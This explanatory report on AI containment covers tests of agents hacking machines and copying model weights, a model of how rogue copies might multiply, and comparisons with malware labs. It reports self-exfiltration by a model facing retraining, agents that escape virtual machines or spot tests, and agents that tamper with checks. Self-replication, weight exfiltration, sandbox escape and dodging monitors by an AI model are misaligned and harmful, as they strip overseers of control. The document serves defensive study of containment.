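Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, then tested a complete sequence. An agent on one computer had to find the flaw in a deliberately vulnerable web application on a second computer, break in, copy a model and its harness across, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents can't access their own, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B.

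Many runs ended immediately because the model refused the task. The published success rates exclude these runs, which is reasonable for measuring ability, but including them lowers the rates.

| Model | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
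| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released in May 2025 and February 2026. Almost all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. So the later steps, where RepliBench had found models weakest, became much less of an obstacle within a year. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

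The team also checked whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals. At those rates, the chance of succeeding on the first try at all three targets would be about one in a thousand, although a real intruder could keep trying. In a separate demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it there.

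These were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw, had none of the defences a company would normally run, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Every target had suitable chips and enough disk space, and the agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. The experiment is strong evidence that models can install working copies once they control a suitable machine, but much weaker evidence that they could take control of a defended one.

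It also measured only the agents' ability to replicate, since the prompt told them to do so. Evidence that models try to replicate without being told to comes from invented situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate while managing a group of machines under operational pressure. They also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

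While these abilities grew, two leading developers gave them less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. A 2024 version made it a checkpoint instead, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

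### Would the copies multiply or die out?

One successful copy does not make a runaway population. Some copies will fail, lose their machines or run out of money, so the number of agents grows only if new ones appear faster than old ones disappear. Crawley and Tanaka express this in an equation borrowed from ecology:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, τ is the average time an agent spends on one attempt to add more agents, q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the share of existing agents lost during τ. The population grows when q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks when q is smaller.

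Suppose each agent makes one attempt per round, each success adds one agent, and a tenth of the agents disappear each round. The population then grows only if the success rate exceeds 10%. At 5%, a population of 1,000 gains 50 agents and loses 100 in a round. A population of 10 would shrink at the same rate, because size makes no difference when agents work alone.

The size of a group matters if its agents share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 agents can raise the success rate to 15% by pooling their discoveries. They now gain an average of 150 agents per round and lose 100, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population grows only above a critical size and otherwise shrinks. If AI agents behave like this, testing a handful of them can't show that ten thousand would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that developers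 gradually enlarge groups of agents in controlled environments and measure how their hacking ability changes.

They call the model a toy theory and do not use it to predict real numbers. It assumes that suitable machines never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. If the number of copies started at one and doubled every hour, it would pass 16 million within a day, so the supply of vulnerable machines with the right chips would soon limit the spread.

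The best reason to doubt the runaway scenario is that an AI system depends on computers that other people control. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, much of it in large data centres whose operators can see how people use their chips. A copy on a rented machine can run only while the provider accepts its payments, and a copy on a stolen machine can run only while the provider doesn't notice. In either case, a provider that investigates can switch the machine off. Air and colleagues list several signs providers could look for, including large file transfers and unusual use of chips. Outside experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI system running wild than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

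But providers may react too slowly. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up in the Palisade tests. Companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report cited by Air and colleagues. Large transfers and busy chips are also normal at any firm that works with AI, so the signs are easy to miss.

The hardware limit is also getting weaker. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models may be months away from being able to replicate on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Reuters reported that these devices include smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Anthropic said that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". The experiments behind the warning were simplified and left out some security steps. In them, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole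 process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could replicate but struggled to finish every step, Reuters added. A model small enough for a TV box is also likely to be worse at hacking than one that fills a rack of chips. A system therefore faces a trade-off between how many machines it can use and how well it can break into them, but this trade-off becomes less severe as small models improve.

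### Could anyone remove a system that had spread?

If only a few copies exist and investigators know where they are, they can remove them through ordinary security work by disconnecting the machines, wiping them and repairing the flaw. Removal becomes harder once copies cross borders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade thinks a chain like the one from Canada to India would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not quickly cut the power even to computers inside the United States.

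*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures for an extreme case in which an AI system is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

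The most destructive measure is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

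Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would be very hard and would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial plants. One approach is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that traffic follows, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This may be more practical, because twelve organisations run the servers and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. All of these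 methods would at best stop the AI system from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to organise the removal of existing copies without the internet.

The third measure is to release other AI programs against the system. Some could spread widely and use up the computing power it needs, and others could find and delete copies of it. The programs deleting copies might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have only stolen machines. But they would need strong hacking abilities, and the restrictions that kept them under human control might also make them lose to the rogue system. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but still highly speculative.

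He concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably undo a global spread, so preventing one is paramount. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he says are probably essential to any overall strategy. These measures depend on governments and companies having agreed beforehand who will act and how. Officials would also need to work out who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

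Prevention is also much easier than stopping a system that has already spread. Before a model's weights leave the developer's servers, the developer can stop the transfer by blocking its own outbound traffic. Afterwards, stopping the spread may require the cooperation of many companies and governments, and a single missed copy could start it again. The weights of open-weight models are already public, so prevention depends on the other steps, which are repairing vulnerable machines, checking who rents powerful chips and detecting unauthorized use of those chips.

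## How does containing an AI differ from containing malware?

Malware analysts have deliberately run hostile programs in laboratories for decades. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes malware containment as the most similar well-studied problem to AI containment, but adds that its requirements are significantly different. Some of the analysts' tools are useful for containing an AI, but many of the assumptions behind those tools no longer hold.

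### How analysts contain malware

An analyst who receives a suspect program usually runs it in a virtual machine that holds nothing of value. Monitoring software records which files the program changes and which computers it tries to contact. The analyst then restores the machine to a saved clean state, which removes the program and undoes its changes. For a closer look, the analyst can use an instruction-level emulator, which imitates a processor in software and runs the program one instruction at a time. This gives a very detailed record but is slow.

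Disconnecting the virtual machine from the internet makes the experiment safe but may also make it useless, because much malware does little until it receives commands from a server that its owners control. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti (2012), in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, rate full isolation as perfect containment but warn that it is likely to bias the results severely, because the program may get no further than trying to connect. Their system, Mozzie, records the traffic between a piece of malware and its servers, learns the pattern, and imitates the servers in later runs. It needed 14 recordings on average, so somebody must first let the malware, or a close relative of it, connect to the real servers.

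Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a "farm" where they had run malware for six years. They first divert all outbound traffic to a "sink", a server that accepts any message and does nothing with it. They then study what the program tried to send, allow the narrowest part that looks like a request for orders, and run the program again. They repeat this until the program receives its orders without any attacks getting out.

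The farm's history shows how easily people can misjudge what is safe to let out. When the team studied a family of spam programs called Waledac, it let one harmless test email reach a Google mail server. The programs introduced themselves to the server with an unusual greeting, which Google recognised, and the farm's addresses ended up on a public blacklist. The team also ran machines infected with Storm, whose relay programs, according to published accounts, did not attack anyone themselves. File-transfer requests then began to arrive at the sink because Storm's operators were trying to use the relays to plant malicious code in other people's web pages. A looser policy based on the published accounts would have let the attacks through.

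In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues reviewed 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware and found that 71% did not describe any safety precautions. Some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

### Quarantining a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action. Once a worm is spreading, a laboratory can't contain it, and defenders have to block its traffic on live networks. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red began infecting web servers that had a particular flaw. It reached almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours, and most of their owners took sixteen days to repair the flaw.

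In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how fast a defence would have to react to contain such a worm. They used a standard equation from the study of epidemics:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which one infected computer reaches vulnerable ones. Each computer infected with Code Red sent about 10 probes a second to random addresses. Roughly 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, so β was 10 × 360,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.00084 per second. At first, then, an infected computer reached a vulnerable one about once every 20 minutes.

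Moore and colleagues simulated one defence that blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected and another that filters out any message containing the worm's recognisable code. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable computers were infected after a day. Blocking addresses met this standard only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, because an infected computer cut off within that time infects, on average, fewer than one other. Filtering gave them almost two hours, because a single update stops every copy at once.

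A worm that sent 100 probes a second would give defenders much less time. To keep it to 10% of vulnerable computers, they would have to react within 3 minutes if they blocked addresses, or within 18 minutes if they filtered traffic. These figures also apply only if the whole internet takes part. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the faster worm still reached at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly the networks reacted.

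An AI system that carried its own weights would spread more slowly than Code Red, because its copies would be far larger and each copy in Palisade's tests took at least half an hour to set up. But it might be harder to filter. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, filtering would work no better than blocking addresses one by one. An agent that writes new commands for each target could create this problem, although the weights file might still be recognisable.

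### Six requirements for an AI container

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets out six things that a container for testing should do:

- It should prevent unintended channels in or out. Blocking the internet is the obvious part, but the system also should not be able to read deleted files left on a disk, or send signals through radio interference. Slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* cite a real demonstration in which a program used a computer's memory in a pattern that created radio signals, and a reprogrammed phone picked them up.
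- It should keep logs and debugging information honest. A programmer who inspects the system's state should see the computation that took place, and not a version that the system chose to display.
- It should support checks that the system can't remove. A tripwire might halt the system if it explores a part of the computer that it has no reason to use. The system also should not be able to study the tripwires in detail.
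- It should make runs reproducible. Researchers who notice odd behaviour can then add more monitoring, repeat the run with the same inputs, and see the same behaviour. Any randomness has to come from a known starting number, called a seed.
- It should allow a reset to a clean state. The system must therefore never be able to rewrite firmware. The slides mention malware that reprograms a hard disk's controller to add code to programs as the computer reads them.
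- It should isolate tests from each other. Two experiments on one machine could otherwise communicate, for instance if one measures small delays that the other causes in shared memory.

Malware analysts need all six to some degree. They are about as strict about resets as an AI laboratory would have to be, because traces of one sample would spoil the study of the next. Kreibich and colleagues could return a virtual machine to a clean state on command and wipe and reload a physical one in about six minutes. They also put each infected machine on its own network, although they could connect machines when an experiment required it.

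Malware analysis and AI containment both need logs that the contained program can't falsify. Some malware alters the operating system so that monitoring tools running on it give false reports. Rossow and colleagues therefore advise analysts to give their monitoring tools higher privileges than the malware has, ideally by running them outside the virtual machine. This advice is among the most useful that malware analysis offers for AI containment, and it applies regardless of who wrote the program or why.

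Malware analysts demand less reproducibility than AI developers do. Graziano and colleagues reproduced only the network's side of a run and left aside the harder problem of making a program behave identically each time. Analysts also use checks differently. The malware farm limited how often infected machines could contact outsiders, and it could shut down a machine that contacted the same target too often. But analysts wouldn't want a check that stopped a program at the first sign of malice, because they want to observe its malicious behavior. AI developers may well want to stop a test as soon as the system first tries to get around a barrier.

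The malware farm was deliberately less strict about channels. Its operators left a narrow one open so that the malware could receive orders, and tried to keep that channel from harming others. A faint radio signal hardly matters when the machine holds no secrets and nobody nearby is listening, but it might matter a great deal if the program inside could use it to pass on a password or reach a person who could help.

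### A finished program and a system at work

The two fields differ most in what they assume about the program's abilities. Malware analysts usually study finished code. It may contain surprises, but its author put them there beforehand. The farm's designers could therefore explicitly assume that the malware would not break out of its virtual machine, which was reasonable for spam programs aimed at home computers.

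A capable AI agent may find and exploit weaknesses in its sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test called SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable models did this with known kinds of weakness that the testers had built in. *The AGI Containment Problem* says a container should hold even if the system turns out to be much more intelligent than its developers expected, because nobody fully knows the abilities of a new system.

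Unlike malware, an AI system also has to be useful. Babcock and colleagues worried that a container would work only until a researcher disabled something essential to get past a restriction. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that sandboxing can slow agents down and make them less practical. With instruction-level emulation, for example, an analyst can wait for one small program to execute slowly, but a company that runs thousands of agents would soon look for a faster option.

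Network access is the hardest thing to restrict without making the agent useless. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, calls it "essential but dangerous". Programming agents need to download software and read documentation, and an approved address may host both a legitimate service and one that an attacker controls. Kreibich and colleagues were confident that they could run malware safely, but saw a possible future problem if its attacks and its requests for orders became so mixed that nobody could tell them apart. With AI agents this problem is routine, because uploads of finished work and of stolen data may use the same command and go to the same place.

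AI also differs from malware in the hardware it needs, although this matters less than Babcock and colleagues expected. The model needs a cluster of graphics chips, but for much office or programming work, the agent's separate workspace can be an ordinary virtual machine. When an agent does AI research, its workspace needs graphics chips too, and these are hard to secure.

| | Malware in a laboratory | An AI system under test or at work |
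|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | | |
| Purpose of the run | To learn what the program does | To learn what the system does, and usually to get work from it |
| Afterwards | Analysts delete it | Developers keep it and may train it further |
| Network | None, or a narrow channel for orders | Regular access to whatever the task requires |
| **Threat assumptions** | | |
| Origin | Finished code by an outsider | The developer's own system, or one from a supplier |
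| Abilities | Set in advance by its author | Partly unknown, even to its developer |
| Vulnerabilities | Usually exploits those its author prepared for | May find new ones during the run |
| Operators | Rarely addresses the analyst | Can address its operators in any output |
| **Tools** | | |
| Hardware | One ordinary computer, real or virtual | Clusters of graphics chips for the model, often an ordinary machine for the workspace |
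| Useful methods | Disposable machines, emulators, imitation servers, filters for known code | Disposable machines, outside monitoring, narrow permissions, approved network routes |
| Methods that fit badly | Full isolation, if the malware needs orders | Emulators, which are slow, and filters for known code, since an agent can write new code |

AI developers have some advantages over malware analysts. Both own the computers they use and can pause what runs on them, but an analyst has no influence over how the malware was made. A developer controls the model's training, and can try to remove any dangerous tendency they find. The developer can also run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times, varying one detail each time. Pausing an AI agent is easy because it can't take its next step without the model.

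Being able to inspect a system helps less than it may appear to. Kreibich and colleagues alternated between experiments and reading the program's instructions to understand the error codes that Storm's programs used, and neither method was enough alone. A model's weights can also be inspected, but they are billions of numbers rather than a list of instructions, and researchers can trace only some of what they do.

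Companies that use somebody else's model have few of these advantages. They didn't train it, they often can't see its weights, and they may run the agent on an employee's own computer. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox designed for this situation, for programming agents on Apple computers. The design assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control of everything inside the sandbox, regardless of whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the agent's own.

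### A worm and an agent in the same virtual machine

Suppose a laboratory has a virtual machine with no network connection and a saved clean state. On Monday, an analyst uses it to run a worm similar to Code Red. On Tuesday, an engineer uses it to run an AI agent assigned to speed up a slow program. A short script inside the machine times the program before and after the agent's changes.

The worm sends probes to random addresses and gets no reply. The agent's machine can't be as isolated because the model runs elsewhere, and commands have to come in and results go out at every step. When the work is finished, the engineer also takes the improved program out and runs it on other computers, whereas the analyst only needs to take out a report.

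Monitoring from outside the virtual machine can reliably record the files and commands in both cases, which is nearly all the analyst needs for the worm. The engineer also needs a reliable timing result, and the agent could edit the timing script, so the script should be somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent's written reasoning can't replace a reliable log, because the model produces that text too. The text therefore doesn't meet the 2016 paper's standard of displaying the actual computation.

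Suppose the monitoring system blocks access to a folder. A worm can respond only in ways its author prepared, while an AI agent may read the error message, infer that a check exists, and try another route to the same files ten steps later. A tripwire that stops the whole run would prevent this, but it would also stop many agents that tried to open the folder by accident.

A second run of the worm will be almost the same as the first if the analyst fixes the clock and the random seed. The agent is much harder to repeat because models normally choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how a busy server groups its calculations can change a word, and the agent may then choose different commands. The engineer can replay the recorded commands exactly, but this does not show whether the agent would choose them again.

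Restoring the saved state removes the worm, unless it has reached the host or the firmware. It also clears the agent's workspace, but the harness's record of the session, any notes the agent keeps for later sessions and the improved program are outside the virtual machine, so they remain. If the developer trains a later model on the record, the run can affect that model too. Babcock and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they suggested preventing a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

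Two worms in separate virtual machines will not affect each other if the machines have no connection. Two agents need the same separation, and they also should not share a notes folder or a store of downloaded software. But two copies of one model may make the same choice without communicating. If an engineer asks one copy to check the other's work, its approval is therefore weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's, however well the two are isolated.

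The virtual machine therefore meets almost all of the malware analyst's needs. It gives the AI engineer a workspace that can be reset and an outer layer of containment, but the engineer needs other measures to ensure that the test result is accurate and the finished program is safe to run.

### Can developers hide the container from the system?

Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how it works, because attackers tend to find out. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues argued that AI containment is different because researchers control all the information the system learns from, which seemed to give developers a further advantage. Developers could withhold manuals for the system's hardware and software, books on psychology and negotiation, and personal details about the staff. A stricter approach would let the system interact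 only with a virtual world that contained few clues about the real one. DeepMind's Atari-playing system was arguably already an example.

This was a fair description of a program that learned only from video games. Developers now train language models on much of the public web, which includes manuals for common virtual machines, databases of known vulnerabilities and research on how to test AI systems. Some models' training data probably also includes the 2017 paper. The UK AI Security Institute publishes the manual for its own testing software, which helps other researchers but also makes the design public.

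A developer could try to filter this material out, as the 2017 paper suggested, though the paper noted that sensitive facts might slip through inside a larger dataset. Filtering can also remove knowledge the agent needs, since an agent that repairs servers has to know how servers work. If the agent can search the web, it may look up what the filter removed.

An agent can also discover facts by experiment. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that a system might work out its environment "the hard way, as humanity has", and reported a disagreement over how much data this would take. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could infer much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that it would need a great deal of gradual observation. This matters less for current models because they start with an enormous amount of data.

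Developers can still hide facts that nobody has published, such as passwords, the exact position of tripwires, and which of several tempting files is a decoy. They can create these details after training and keep them outside the agent's workspace. The details may still leak through error messages, or through records of old tests that later become training data, so developers should change them regularly. In ordinary security work, engineers likewise assume that the attacker knows the design and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace.

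It is especially hard to hide from a system whether a particular run is a test. For decades, malware has checked for signs of a laboratory, and some of it stops working when it detects a virtual machine. The malware farm got around this by running such samples on a set of small physical computers. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies this experience to AI agents and says that recent safety studies have demonstrated parts of the same risk, though only preliminarily and under controlled conditions.

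They recommend testing an agent with several harnesses and reporting the worst result, using realistic "shadow" environments where actions have no permanent effects, and retesting the agent at unpredictable times after release. They also recommend treating attempts to probe the environment as a warning sign. Probing is a strong sign of malware, but honest agents often begin by checking which operating system and tools they have. The warning sign for agents would therefore have to be more specific, such as searching for monitoring software when the task doesn't require it.

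The 2017 claim therefore holds for fresh, specific secrets but not for general knowledge of how containers work. A container for a current model should stay secure even if the model has learned the design of every product in it.

### Is a hostile program the right thing to imagine?

Some critics think containment research borrowed the wrong framing from computer security. Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, object that it "presupposes a binary world" in which the AI system competes with everyone else until one side wins. They also think the literature describes danger in overly human terms. They point out that which software counts as "malicious" depends on whose side one takes, because from the AI system's point of view the container might be the malicious program.

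As an alternative, they organise the field's concepts into a hierarchy of five levels, with humans, artificial general intelligence and the "cyber world" as its three kinds of agent. This may help researchers use terms consistently. But the scheme keeps the picture they criticise, because its active relationships are still either attack or defence.

The criticism applies to some writing about superintelligence but fits the technical work less well. *The AGI Containment Problem* is about accidents and defects, and its Mario-playing AI isn't hostile. An engineer can also design for a hostile system without believing that the system is hostile, just as the designer of a bank vault does not assume that every customer is a thief. But if assuming hostility leads to restrictions that make ordinary work impossible, people will find ways around them.

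In a second paper, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby treat artificial general intelligence as potentially malicious software and take a different lesson from security practice. Traditional defences such as antivirus programs are often "stovepiped", meaning that each works separately and shares little information with the others. Pittman and colleagues warn that a container built this way would have gaps between its barriers that an AI system might get through.

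They offer no experiment to support this, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose one team blocks the sandbox's internet access but lets it reach an in-house server for software downloads. Another team gives that server internet access so it can fetch the software. Each rule is sensible, but together they give the sandbox a route to the internet that neither team intended.

Joining the barriers too closely would create a different risk. Babcock and colleagues want the barriers to be dissimilar so that one flaw doesn't open all of them, and a single control program for the whole container could introduce such a flaw. The criticism is probably best read as a call to test the container as a whole and send its alarms to the same people, while keeping the barriers separate.

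### The AI system as an insider

Other writers think an untrustworthy employee is a better comparison. Malware arrives from outside without permission, whereas a working agent has an account, permissions and a legitimate job. An agent with permission to delete a database can delete it without escaping from anything. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes the comparison in its title, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes trusted agents that could steal data or alter records under a valid identity.

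*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acts against people's intentions because of goals it acquired in training, with no outside attacker. It compares such an agent to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the organisation's aims. The employee seems loyal, does valuable work and passes every security audit until an unusual situation reveals how their aims differ from the organisation's.

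The survey concludes that no test before release can detect an agent of this kind, but this follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly whenever anyone tests them. A real agent with a mistaken goal might reveal it in some tests, so testing can reduce the risk even though passing does not prove that the agent is safe.

Several methods for dealing with human insiders apply directly to AI agents. An organisation can give each agent only the access its job needs, require a second approval for dangerous actions, and cancel an account as soon as something looks wrong. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended the first of these, which engineers call least privilege. Organisations can also monitor and test agents more thoroughly than people, by recording everything an agent does and rehearsing a risky task many times with the same agent before allowing it to do the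 task for real.

Other methods depend on the insider being human. Agents have no career history to check and don't get tired, and there is little reason to expect the threat of dismissal or prison to deter them as it deters people. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* notes that traditional insider threats depend on human motivation and limited attention, while the risk from agents comes from their autonomy. Few employees could find a new vulnerability in a virtual machine, so companies rarely build their internal security to withstand someone who can.

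Scale is an even bigger problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. They have broad access, as insiders do, and can act in large numbers, as outsiders can. Security systems are usually designed for either many users with little access or a few trusted people with a lot. Methods that rely on human investigators may not keep up with thousands of agents with broad access working all day.

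The more useful comparison depends on what the system is doing. A new model in its first tests needs no access to real accounts, so its developers can use disposable machines and block everything by default, as malware laboratories do. Once the model starts work as an agent, it needs permissions, and insider security is a better guide to limiting them. At that point people can't review every action, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic. If the monitor is itself an AI model, developers have to test it as part of the container, and it may share weaknesses with the agent it monitors.

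## Which technical barriers exist, and how are they combined?

No single product meets all six requirements for a container, so engineers combine several. Products of the same kind tend to share weak points, so Babcock and colleagues advise using tools from as many of their five categories as possible: programming-language protections, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, emulators and air gaps.

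Babcock and colleagues also grade barriers by how much they burden a project. Light containment is about as much trouble as adding a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work but keeps its cost within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment severely limits use of the system, for example by running all of it as an encrypted computation or by putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. The researchers expected responsible teams to accept medium containment once they knew their system might be near human level, but expected teams in a race to refuse heavy containment.

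### Barriers inside the computer

The innermost barrier is the programming language. In older languages such as C++, common mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker overwrite data that a program depends on. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent most of these mistakes. In principle, a program written in one of these languages with no instructions for using the network can't use it, however intelligent the program is. But *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that programs in safe languages usually call libraries written in unsafe ones, and that hardware faults can corrupt memory even when the code is correct. The main drawback is that machine-learning libraries rely heavily on C++ for speed, and replacing them would take years.

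For current agents, a safe language protects the harness and tools more than it restrains the model. An agent with a command line can write a new program in any available language, so the other barriers have to work on code that nobody has checked.

An operating-system sandbox is the next barrier. A program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. Sandboxes such as seccomp on Linux and Capsicum on FreeBSD disable most of these requests before any risky code starts. They barely slow the program down, but somebody has to work out which requests it needs, and the program will break if the list leaves any out. The kernel still handles the remaining requests, and it is a very large program with flaws of its own.

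A software container gives a program its own restricted view of the machine. If a task involves one folder, the program inside can see that folder and nothing else on the disk. Containers start quickly and are easy to copy, so programmers used them long before AI agents became a concern. Every container on a machine relies on the host's kernel, which leaves the same gap as the operating-system sandbox, so combining the two helps less than it seems to.

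A virtual machine removes this dependence by running a separate kernel for the code inside. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host and gives it simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Code that takes over the inner kernel controls only the virtual machine, but it can still attack the hypervisor and the software that simulates the devices. Virtual machines also use more memory than containers and take longer to start.

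A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down virtual machine with very few simulated devices. It contains less code, so it has fewer places for flaws, and it starts fast enough for an operator to give every task a fresh one and delete it afterwards. Some software is incompatible with it because that software expects devices that have been removed.

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the ordinary virtual machine he used on his own computer, and counted three escapes. The agent had an advantage, because he started it on the host and let it work its way in and out. Even so, he concluded that people can no longer assume that a virtual machine alone will hold a sufficiently advanced agent. Updates helped only partly. After he installed every update his system offered, the agent used public flaws that had not yet been repaired on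 his system. It had to search for unknown flaws only after he rebuilt the virtual-machine software from its newest source code, and even then its escape relied partly on an older flaw whose repair had not reached his system.

A few small pieces of software come with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification, but most virtual-machine products do not.

### Barriers around the computer

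Network filtering limits the damage if code gets control of a machine. The safest rule is to block every connection except those on a short list. Separate identity and permission rules control what a program may do once it has connected. For example, they can let it read from a storage service but not write to it.

An agent can still reach anything the filter permits, including any in-house server with its own internet access. Filters also take staff time because each new project needs a different list. A tired engineer may approve a whole domain when the agent needs only one file.

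Some exceptions are avoidable. The technology news site The Stack quoted Jason Keirstead, technology chief of LangGuard AI, as calling it "entirely unnecessary" for OpenAI's sandboxed agents to reach a shared service that stored software downloads. OpenAI had a reason for the connection, since some tasks require an agent to install software. But an operator can often put the software in the sandbox beforehand, which takes preparation and some disk space but no connection.

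An air gap provides the most isolation because it blocks every ordinary network route, including those that a carelessly written rule would have left open. Radio emissions remain a possible route. Shielding can suppress them, but *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that such shielding is mainly a military technology. Staff are another weakness, because they must carry data in and out by hand and may create an unofficial connection when that becomes too tiresome. As the first section explained, an air gap also does not make test results reliable.

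Air gaps are also difficult for a large AI developer to use because the agent's workspace, the model, the logs and the login system are on different machines that must constantly exchange data. An air gap around the workspace alone would stop the agent from working. An air gap around all of these machines would enclose thousands of computers, with many possible routes between them.

### Why graphics chips and clusters are harder to isolate

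Virtual machines depend on protections that were built into ordinary processors over decades. These protections keep each program's memory separate and reserve certain instructions for the kernel. A graphics chip is a second processor with its own memory and complicated firmware, and it needs direct access to parts of the host's memory to be fast. The driver, the software that controls the chip, is large and complicated and runs with high privileges.

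In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock and colleagues warned that graphics chips shared memory with the host without the protections that ordinary processors have. Chip makers have since added some protections, including ways to divide one chip between several users, but operators still face a trade-off. Giving a virtual machine a whole chip avoids sharing it with other tasks, but puts untrusted code in direct contact with the hardware and makes it harder to be sure that a reset has cleared everything. Sharing the chip is cheaper, but puts tasks that should be isolated from each other on the same hardware. As partial fixes, Babcock and colleagues suggested checking and limiting the commands that programs may send to the chip, and modifying open-source drivers to expose less, but they were not sure how best to deal with the risk.

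Clusters are also hard to contain, because training a large model takes many machines that constantly exchange data, while the usual sandboxing tools protect one machine. Eight machines have 28 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500, too many to review one by one. Engineers therefore tend to treat all the machines in a cluster as trusted, so a flaw in one may expose the rest. The machines also share storage, a scheduler that assigns work, and a log collection system.

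Babcock and colleagues proposed connecting the machines to each other but not to the internet. Each machine would run the AI system with few privileges and an enforcement program with many. This arrangement still needs a way to get results out. It also needs enforcement programs that don't all have the same flaw, which is difficult when every machine runs the same software.

### Tripwires

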